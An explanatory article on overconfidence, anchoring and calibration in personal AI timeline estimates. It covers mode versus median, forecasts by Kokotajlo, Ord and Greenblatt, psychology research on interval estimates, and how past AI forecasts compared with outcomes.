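# Overconfidence and anchoring in personal AI timeline estimates, and how to reduce them

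## What an AI timeline estimate says

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People use these estimates when they choose careers, fund research or decide how urgently governments should prepare. Since nobody knows the date, a careful estimate is a probability distribution. The forecaster spreads 100% of their belief over the possible dates, including very distant ones and sometimes "never".

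Overconfidence and anchoring are common in estimates of this kind. An overconfident forecaster states a narrower range than their knowledge supports. An anchored forecaster drifts toward a number they saw first, perhaps in a question or in somebody else's forecast. Psychologists have studied both faults in other settings for about fifty years. Spotting them in an AI timeline requires some statistical terms, because people often quote a single year from a distribution without saying whether it is the median, the mode or some other point.

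### Reading a distribution

A forecaster can draw a timeline as either of two curves. The first shows the probability that a milestone arrives in each year, and its highest point is the mode, the most likely year. The second, the cumulative curve, adds up those probabilities to show the chance that the milestone has arrived by each date. The median is the date when the cumulative curve reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the date when it reaches 10% to the date when it reaches 90%, leaving a 10% chance on either side.

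Charts of expert surveys usually plot cumulative probability. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a shaded band covers the middle half of the respondents' curves. A slowly rising curve means that a typical respondent is unsure of the date, while a wide band means that respondents disagree with one another.

Most timelines are skewed toward later dates, with a long right tail, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could take a century. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular timeline forecasts, also attributes the skew to an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and the human research workforce, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

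The lognormal distribution is a convenient shape for such a belief because it is symmetrical in ratios, so waiting more than twice the median is as likely as waiting less than half of it. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 6 years and a 90% chance of arriving within 25. Those two numbers determine the whole curve. The 90th percentile is 25/6, or about 4.2, times the median, so the 10th percentile is the median divided by 4.2, or about 1.4 years.

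The mode takes one more step. Let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time. A normal distribution has its 90th percentile 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so σ = ln(25/6) / 1.28 ≈ 1.11. The mode of a lognormal equals the median times e^(−σ²), which here is 6 × 0.29, or about 1.7 years. Its mean equals the median times e^(σ²/2), about 11 years. The cumulative form of the same belief looks like this:

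| Years from now | Chance that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 25 | 90% |

This forecaster could truthfully say that the most likely date for the milestone is less than two years away, that there is a 50% chance it comes within six years, that the average wait is eleven years, or that anything from a year and a half to twenty-five years would be unsurprising. The first answer sounds alarming, while the last sounds like an admission of ignorance. Someone who read all four would probably think they came from different forecasters.

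The mode is the easiest of these to misread. In the example, the most likely single year is the second one from now, but the forecaster gives it only an 11% probability. Someone who calls that year "most likely" still puts the odds at about eight to one that the milestone will arrive in some other year.

### Kokotajlo's forecast and the title "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, is known for short timelines. He publishes full probability distributions for milestones such as "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that most people should hold broad timelines, describes Kokotajlo's TED-AI distribution as of early 2026. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would arrive by then. The median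 was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

Ord also divided the distribution by US presidential terms, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. He thinks most people who heard only the median, four years, would take it to mean three to five years. They would miss the one-in-ten chance of arrival within a year and the one-in-ten chance of a wait beyond 25 years.

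Kokotajlo's TED-AI median has since moved about a year and a half earlier, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update, citing Kokotajlo's forecast page, gave the new median as November 2028.

The best-known example of confusing the mode with the median is "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes in detail how AI systems might automate AI research and reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Many readers took the title for the year the authors expected. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). By February 2025 it had moved to 2028. Co-author Eli Lifland's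 median was 2031 at publication.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained the choice of 2027 in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. It was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, and "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", which the team did not expect but would not rule out. Lifland later gave much the same account in episode *50* of the AXRP podcast (2026). He said every team member saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

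Lifland mentioned a further difficulty with telling the most likely story. If there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event, the most likely outcome in any given month is that none happens. An author who picks the most likely outcome month by month will therefore write a story with no such events, even though the chance of at least one over three years is about 67%. Delays work the same way. Each setback may be improbable, but a story that leaves them all out will reach its ending sooner than its authors' median.

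When the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts, newspapers compared different kinds of estimate. The group complained that the Washington Post had compared the old mode, 2027, with Kokotajlo's new median, December 2030. This suggested a delay of three to four years, but the median had moved by two to three. The Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the output of the group's new model when every input is set to its median value. That output can differ a good deal from the median of the model's full range of simulations, and the inputs shown were Lifland's, not Kokotajlo's. The journalists were not solely to blame, since the group conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

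Some public predictions give a date but no probability. The AI company Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines how likely the company thinks this is. Some of Anthropic's statements, such as those with the words "we expect", seem to imply a probability above 50%, but others do not. Without a stated probability, readers cannot tell whether the date is a median, a mode or an early possibility.

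### Fixing the milestone

Two people's dates are comparable only if they refer to the same event. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people across most mental work, but forecasters use the term for quite different events. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds several definitions among them. The AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus has four conditions, one of which involves robotics, so an AI could do most remote office work and still fail the test. None of the conditions covers carrying out long projects or producing new scientific insights, so an AI might also pass while being unable to do most remote jobs.

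Estimated dates for different AI milestones can be decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, cites a survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, where machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for full automation of labor, which covers all occupations.

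Even a single forecaster has several timelines, one for each milestone. Besides TED-AI, the AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Someone who says 2028, meaning the Automated Coder, may agree completely with someone who says 2030, meaning TED-AI. When the host of AXRP asked Lifland why the scenario had superhuman AI arriving in 2027, Lifland first asked which milestone the host meant, then recalled 2027 as Kokotajlo's early median for AGI and thought the median for superintelligence might have been 2030.

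A forecast can also be conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowdown. Before then, some of its authors had been making that assumption while its published materials implied the opposite. A person who expects regulation to delay AI by three years could accept every technical judgment in such a forecast and still give a later date.

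A forecaster has to give up some relevance to planning to get a sharply defined milestone that others can check. Ord points out that with a milestone like the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, the forecast depends on the last 1%, some of which people may keep because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. The date is then a poor guide to when AI becomes powerful enough to matter for planning.

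Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement over AGI to definitions, but they also note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. People who agree on the milestone can still disagree about AGI, and only that remaining disagreement is about AI itself rather than definitions.

### Calibration, overconfidence, directional bias and anchoring

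Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten predictions about next year's AI models, and sees seven come true, is well calibrated on those predictions. Calibration is measured over a set of forecasts, so a single AGI date cannot demonstrate it, whether or not the date turns out to be right.

Overconfidence here means giving ranges that are too narrow, or probabilities that are too extreme, for what one knows. Psychologists call this overprecision. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast, suspected overconfidence in the group's own model and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

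Directional bias is a tendency to give dates that are consistently too early or consistently too late, however wide the range is. For example, AI researchers surveyed in 2022 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, but 80,000 Hours judges that it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

Anchoring happens when a number someone saw earlier shifts their later estimate more than the information it carries justifies. For example, a person has anchored on the title "AI 2027" if seeing it makes their median earlier, even though it taught them nothing about AI.

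The last part of that definition matters because moving toward other people's numbers is often reasonable. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. In the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, Lifland could not remember the exact reason but thought it was at least partly "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". The change was a proper response to evidence if those people supplied good arguments or their judgment deserved some weight, but it was anchoring if their numbers simply became familiar. The record, including Lifland's recollection, does not establish which happened.

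A single miss is hard to diagnose. Suppose someone gives an 80% interval of 2028 to 2031 and the milestone arrives in 2035. The range may have been too narrow or too early, or the person may have started from 2027 and adjusted too little. It may also have been bad luck, since a well-calibrated forecaster expects one milestone in ten to arrive after the interval ends. The cause matters because widening the range helps against overconfidence but doesn't correct a tendency to guess too early or too late. An interval of 2050 to 2100 is very wide but would still miss an arrival in 2030.

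### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

A timeline can also legitimately reflect other people's opinions, and forecasters use two terms to keep track of their influence. EA Forum's *Independent impression* defines an independent impression as a belief formed without deferring to what others believe, while an all-things-considered view allows for such deference. The entry traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias, who regretted the lack of an accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. According to the entry, Gregory Lewis later drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

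An independent impression can draw on other people's reasons. If a colleague points out that data centres take years to build, and this persuades the forecaster to move their median from 2031 to 2033, the new date is still their independent impression. If the forecaster then moves to 2036 only because several careful forecasters expect later dates, they have deferred, and 2036 is their all-things-considered view.

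Even a formal model can mix a forecaster's own reading of the evidence with deference to others. One input to the AI Futures Project's August model is the time it takes for the speed-up AI gives programmers to double. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied about three and a half months. Kokotajlo entered five, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that growth is slower. A reader could easily mistake the resulting date for Kokotajlo's own reading of the data.

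The AI Futures Project also uses "all-things-considered" in its own sense, for a forecast that an author has adjusted for factors missing from the model. In January 2026 Lifland placed the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the project's model did, and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, because the model did not include the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. A forecaster can make an adjustment like the one to TED-AI without deferring to anyone else.

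Mistaking forecasts adjusted toward other people's views for independent ones can make a group look better informed than it is. Suppose one forecaster's independent median is 2030 and another's is 2040, and each moves halfway toward the other. Both now report 2035. An outsider who sees them agree may think 2035 is well supported, although their own readings of the evidence are still ten years apart.

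## Why stated ranges are too narrow

Disagreement among forecasters can reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the outcome. If two people give date ranges that don't overlap, at least one range will miss. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who works on the security of AI models, applied this reasoning to a survey of AI predictions and concluded that almost all participants were overconfident.

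### Carlini's survey

*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) invited readers to forecast the answers to thirty questions about AI, once for 2027 and once for 2030. The topics included the value of the leading AI companies, unemployment and the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. For many questions, readers had to give a 90% interval, a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. One of these questions was what percentage of the other entrants the best AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest.

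Carlini (2025) plotted the replies to that question, and every possible result for 2027 fell outside at least half of the intervals. At least half of the respondents were therefore certain to be wrong, though any of them could have avoided this by answering "0 to 100".

To find this limit, take each possible outcome and count the intervals that contain it. The largest count is the most people who can be right. In symbols, if c(x) of n intervals contain the value x, the share of people who turn out to be right is c(x)/n at the true value, and this can never exceed the maximum of c(x)/n over all values. Suppose five people give 90% intervals for the year a milestone arrives:

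| Forecaster | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| A | 2027–2029 |
| B | 2028–2032 |
| C | 2029–2031 |
| D | 2031–2038 |
| E | 2035–2050 |

Three intervals contain 2029 (A, B and C), three contain 2031 (B, C and D), and no year lies in more than three. At most 60% of the group can therefore be right, while well-calibrated people would average 90%. The calculation doesn't show who is overconfident. If E widened their interval to 2027–2050, the limit would rise to 80%, but the other four people would be no better calibrated.

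One question isn't enough to show that a group is overconfident, because well-calibrated people sometimes miss and may all miss together. Suppose at most half the group can be right on a fraction p of the questions, and everyone is right on the rest. The overall hit rate, the share of intervals that contain the truth, is then at most 0.5p + (1 − p). It can reach 90% only if p is 0.2 or less, which is at most six questions in thirty. Carlini gives the figure of one half for the programming question and describes the overconfidence as consistent across all thirty.

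Some replies were odd in other ways. A few people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. On the programming question, some people's entire range was below the middle of the field, where Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 model could probably already place. Many ranges for unemployment left out 4%, which was close to the rate at the time, so those respondents were at least 90% sure that the rate would change.

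The respondents were readers of Carlini's website who chose to take part, so the survey can't establish how overconfident AI researchers are. They may also have pictured different programming contests, in which case two ranges that don't overlap could both be right. Comparing ranges can reveal overconfidence but can't rule it out, because ranges that all overlap could still all be wrong.

### Hit rates outside AI

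Psychologists usually measure overconfidence with factual questions, such as the length of the Nile, because they can check the answers immediately. In a review citing Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa's classic study among others, Moore and Healy report that people's 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time.

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman found that the main cause of such low hit rates was that people's intervals were too narrow throughout, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval cut to 40% of its proper width will contain the truth about 49% of the time. Inconsistent widths also contributed. A person whose intervals are the right width on average, but who makes some too wide and others too narrow, will lose more hits on the narrow ones than they gain on the wide ones.

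Forecasts are a closer comparison for AI timelines than trivia questions, whose answers are already known. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, surveyed the chief financial officers of American companies every quarter from 2001 to 2011. They asked for the expected return on the S&P 500 over the next year, with an 80% interval around it. The actual return fell inside that interval in 36.3% of the 13,346 forecasts.

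All the executives in a given quarter were predicting the same return, so those thousands of forecasts cover only about forty outcomes, including the 2008 crash. A run of unusual years could have made even reasonable intervals miss often. But the intervals were also narrow compared with past returns. The average interval spanned 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of past one-year returns spanned 42.2, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide. On a bell curve, an interval a third of the proper width would contain about 34% of outcomes even if it were centred correctly. Narrowness alone could therefore explain nearly all of the shortfall.

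Experience helped the executives only a little. Benefits Canada reported that in a follow-up by some of the same researchers, executives whose interval missed the outcome widened their next one by about 7.5 percentage points, but needed to widen it by a further 23.1 points. Even those with the longest forecasting records remained overconfident. Someone forecasting the arrival of AGI gets far less practice, because the event can happen only once.

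Professional economic forecasters have a similar record. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore examined 16,559 forecasts of the American economy made since 1968 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that the forecasters were on average 53% confident and right 23% of the time. When they claimed to be certain, they were right about two-thirds of the time. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024) adds that the forecasts had little optimistic bias. The main problem was therefore that the ranges were too narrow, which shifting every forecast up or down wouldn't have fixed.

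Stated ranges can also become too narrow as people forecast further ahead. Economists at the New York Fed used the same survey to compare forecasters' stated uncertainty with their later errors. The two matched reasonably well for forecasts less than a year ahead, but not for longer ones. According to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), the forecasters underestimated how much conditions could change over a year or two. Most AI timelines cover longer periods than that.

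Knowing a subject well may not make people less overconfident. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, which should have made them contain the right answer more often, but they were also narrower. The two effects cancelled out, leaving experts and novices about equally overconfident. An AI researcher could likewise have a more accurate median than an outsider and still give ranges that miss just as often.

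*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports a survey from the early months of Covid-19 in which experts gave 75% intervals for four quantities, including deaths and infections by the end of the year. On average, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the experts' intervals. Non-experts did worse, even those who were good with numbers. Most experts underestimated the pandemic's severity, whereas experts had overestimated the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Wider ranges would have helped in both epidemics, while a general rule to expect worse would have failed for Ebola.

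Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers and said how sure they were than when they gave ranges. In a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, thousands of participants gave probabilities for stated events, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points. They had help from training and carefully designed questions. Someone who gives a poor 80% interval for AGI may therefore do better when asked for the chance that it arrives by 2030. Scored forecasts on AI questions test overconfidence about AI more directly.

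### What makes people's ranges narrow

Experiments have given little support to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 suggestion that people start from a best guess and move outward from it, but stop too soon. The suggestion is plausible. Someone who thinks 2032 is the most likely date for a milestone might try 2030 and 2035 as the ends of the range and see nothing obviously wrong with them. But if this were why ranges are too narrow, people who wrote down a best guess first should give narrower ones. They generally haven't, and in some experiments their ranges were wider.

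Ranges may also be too narrow because people build them from the few possibilities that come to mind. Suppose a forecaster thinks of n scenarios, each a random draw from the ways the future could go, and uses the earliest and latest arrival dates as the ends of the range. The real outcome is one more draw, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ordering of the n + 1 dates. It falls outside the range only if it comes first or last, so the range contains it with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). Four scenarios give 60%, nine give 80%, and nineteen give 90%. Most people think of fewer than nineteen scenarios, and the ones they do think of often resemble each other, which makes the true probability lower than the formula gives.

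One experiment offers some indirect support for this idea. It asked people for 80% intervals in two ways. When people gave the whole range at once, the truth fell inside 39% of the intervals. When they estimated the low and high ends separately, it fell inside 57%. Thinking about each end separately may bring more possibilities to mind, although the result doesn't rule out other explanations.

The best direct evidence concerns a different mistake, counting only the uncertainty within one's own picture of the world. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked people about quantities that vary in a known way, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. A good answer must allow for both the differences between workers' commutes and the respondent's uncertainty about how long commutes typically are and how much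 they vary. Using census figures, the researchers could compare the spread of people's answers with that of real commutes.

In three experiments by Soll and colleagues, people's distributions were about as spread out as the real ones. That would be right for someone who knew the census figures, but these people didn't, so their distributions should have been wider. They knew that they lacked information but didn't know how to widen their distributions to account for it. Alpert and Raiffa had implored their subjects to admit what they didn't know and to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning the far ends of their ranges, but Soll and colleagues' result suggests that admitting ignorance isn't enough.

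In *Wide of the mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) asked people about chance devices, such as a board on which a ball bounces through rows of pegs into one of several bins, and found that their distributions were wider than the true odds. Yet their confidence intervals still contained too few of the results. Soll and colleagues' distinction explains how both can be true. A person can spread their probabilities more widely than the ball scatters and still be overconfident, if they have misjudged where it usually lands and haven't allowed for that error.

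A forecaster can easily make the same mistake with an AI timeline. Suppose a model gives a median of 2033 with a standard deviation of three years, and the forecaster thinks the median itself could be off, with a standard deviation of four years. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the total standard deviation is √(3² + 4²), or five years. The 80% interval should then extend 6.4 years on each side of the median. The model's own 80% interval extends only 3.8 years on each side and would contain the true date about 56% of the time. Running the model ten thousand times wouldn't correct this, because every run shares the same assumptions.

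People may also give narrow ranges because they are more useful. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a dinner guest who says "5:30ish", which the host would rather hear than the safer "between 5 and 8". Experiments by Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster in the 1990s support this idea. People often preferred a narrow range that missed the truth to a wide one that contained it. A commenter on the essay objected that people may well use something like 50% intervals at dinner, but a researcher who asks for a 90% interval has told them to use a wider one. That is a fair reason to count the narrow answer as wrong, but a preference for informative answers could still explain the mistake. It probably affects AI forecasters too, because "2029 or 2030" gets more attention than "some time between next year and 2060".

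These causes can operate together, and none of the experiments measured how much each one narrows the ranges people give for AI timelines. Forecasters can still check their own estimates for each cause.

### Whether expert disagreement calls for a broad range

Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should hold a broad distribution over dates when experts persistently disagree about when AI will transform the world. These experts come from different fields and have different evidence. Ord points out that when two people are equally good judges, each is closer to the truth half the time. To hold a narrow range, a person has to think it very unlikely that any of the informed people who disagree with them see the matter more clearly.

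Ord adds that the experts' own distributions are broad. He compares three 2023 forecasts of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, by Kokotajlo, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped considerably, and Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable choice. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord himself forecasts transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

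Giving even a small weight to a peer who expects later arrival can move the upper end of a forecaster's range by years. Suppose one forecaster has an 80% interval of 2028 to 2035 and is certain that the milestone will arrive by 2040. A peer gives it no chance before 2032, a 50% chance by 2042 and an 80% chance by 2050. If the first forecaster weights both views equally, the combined chance of arrival by 2050 is half of 100% plus half of 80%, or 90%, so the upper end of the interval moves from 2035 to 2050. If the peer gets only one-fifth of the weight, the combined chance by 2042 is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%, or 90%, so the upper end moves to 2042. If the peer's chance of arrival by 2040 is about 40%, the forecaster can keep the upper end at or before 2040 only by giving the peer no more than about one chance in six of being right.

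The calculation assumes that both people are forecasting the same milestone under the same assumptions about regulation. Otherwise they may not disagree, and their dates shouldn't be averaged as if they did. Peers' dates also deserve less weight if the peers copied each other, since ten people repeating one forecast supply little more evidence than one person making it.

Forecasters also risk counting the same doubt twice. A forecaster who is unsure whether automated research will speed up AI progress may already have put a third of their probability on a slow path. If they then meet someone confident of the slow path, they should widen their range only if that person's judgment makes the slow path more likely than they had thought. But a forecaster who left the slow path out altogether should treat the disagreement as a warning that their range may be too narrow. The financial executives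 seem to have responded in roughly this way, since Ben-David and colleagues found that they gave wider ten-year ranges when they disagreed more with one another about long-term returns. Those ranges were still too narrow, although less so than the one-year ranges.

A narrow range is sometimes justified even when experts disagree. Someone who has seen an internal version of an AI system pass a test can reasonably be confident that the public version will pass it within months, even if outside experts' estimates differ by years. A short horizon or a long record of accurate forecasts on similar questions can also support a narrow range. But few people have evidence this good about a milestone as distant and broad as transformative AI, and Ord's conclusion is meant for "most of us". For most people his argument seems right, although it helps more with choosing the width of a range than with choosing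 its centre. For example, Kokotajlo and Ord both have broad distributions, but their medians for similar milestones are about eight years apart.

In a reply to Ord, Ryan Greenblatt accepted the case for broad distributions but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. In his view, early cases are more dangerous, are easier to plan for because the world would still look familiar, and get less attention than they need. He also expected work aimed at early dates to be more useful if AI came later than work aimed at later dates would be if AI came early.

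The reasoning is sound whenever the difference in value is large enough. Suppose early arrival has a 25% chance, and a project designed for it would do four times as much good if it happens as a long-term project would do if it doesn't. The early project has an expected value of 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the long-term one 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so a person can sensibly plan for the less likely case. Ord agrees that people should hedge against early arrival but suspects that the AI safety community may already lean too far that way. He estimates only about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

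One lesson from Greenblatt is that a person's plans are a poor guide to their probabilities. Someone who works only on what could happen by 2029 may still think a later date more likely, and has no reason to narrow their range to match their work. Greenblatt also keeps his stated probabilities fairly close to the view he held before deferring to others, so that people don't defer to opinions that are themselves based on deference. Giving full weight to others' views makes his distribution a bit wider and its median later, but also raises his probability of very early arrival.

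Ranges can also be too wide. A well-calibrated person's 80% intervals should miss one time in five. If someone gives twenty such intervals on unrelated questions and none misses, that suggests their ranges are too wide, because well-calibrated intervals would all be right only about 1% of the time. A very wide range for AI timelines can also imply a strong claim. Someone who says that transformative AI is equally likely in each of the next hundred years may think they are being modest, but they are giving it only a 5% chance in the next five. Ord, whose 80% interval is nearly as long, puts that chance at about 20%.

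## How past AI forecasts turned out

Several groups have checked large sets of AI forecasts against what happened. Forecasters since 2022 have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on difficult tests. Forecasts from the 2010s show no consistent bias toward faster or slower progress. Company leaders have often predicted dates that were too early in their well-known forecasts.

A group of forecasters is overconfident if outcomes fall outside its ranges too often, on either side. Many published scorings can't test for this because they compare outcomes only with the group's medians, and the test requires ranges or probabilities. Medians are enough to check for directional bias, which appears when outcomes keep landing on the same side of them.

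### A tournament held in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and superforecasters, people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score them on 38 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that then happened:

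| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

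Forecasters can give a low probability to something that happens because their range is too narrow or because its centre is too late. If the superforecasters' forecast for Olympiad gold followed a bell curve, the 2.3% they gave it means the real date was about two standard deviations before their central one. They would have given it a 10% chance if they had made their range 56% wider, or if they had kept the width and moved the centre 0.7 standard deviations earlier. A single outcome can't show which correction they needed, but all four outcomes came faster than expected, which suggests the centre was too late.

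The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were evidently not pessimistic about technology in general. The median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Expecting faster progress in every field would have improved their AI forecasts but made their climate forecasts worse.

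Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules work well for these.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

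People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict how AI would develop during 2025. It found most of them through posts on X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their medians compare with the outcomes as follows:

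| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
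| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast, but two were so close that they hardly count as errors. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on it, because these would suggest that a model could carry out dangerous attacks. Many respondents extrapolated revenue growth of two or three times a year, but revenue grew by about 4.8 times. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the gap.

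This comparison sets outcomes against medians, so it shows only whether forecasts were too high or too low. The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those probabilities average 52%, so three increases out of three is a little surprising, but three decisions by one company are too few to judge anyone's calibration.

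*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, which surveys 339 experts from industry, universities and policy every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

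The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. But a reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had already solved three between them.

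Another question used the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a given success rate. When the panel answered in April and May 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success had been 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model three days before the survey closed.

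Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and later scored five of his own forecasts. He had been more optimistic about AI than most panelists, yet his forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was 32%, lower than the AI Digest group's median for the end of 2025. The results for the time horizon, the share of work done with AI and the revenue of leading AI companies fell inside his intervals. His forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were much too low.

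Todd's misses suggest a directional error, but three hits out of five are weak evidence of overconfidence. If his intervals ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the percentiles LEAP collects, a well-calibrated person would expect two or three hits. Even with 80% intervals, they would get three or fewer about 26% of the time. The count is also provisional, because the time horizon and revenue forecasts are for the end of 2026.

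### Unsolved mathematics problems

The largest recorded forecasting error was about original mathematics. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest round, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

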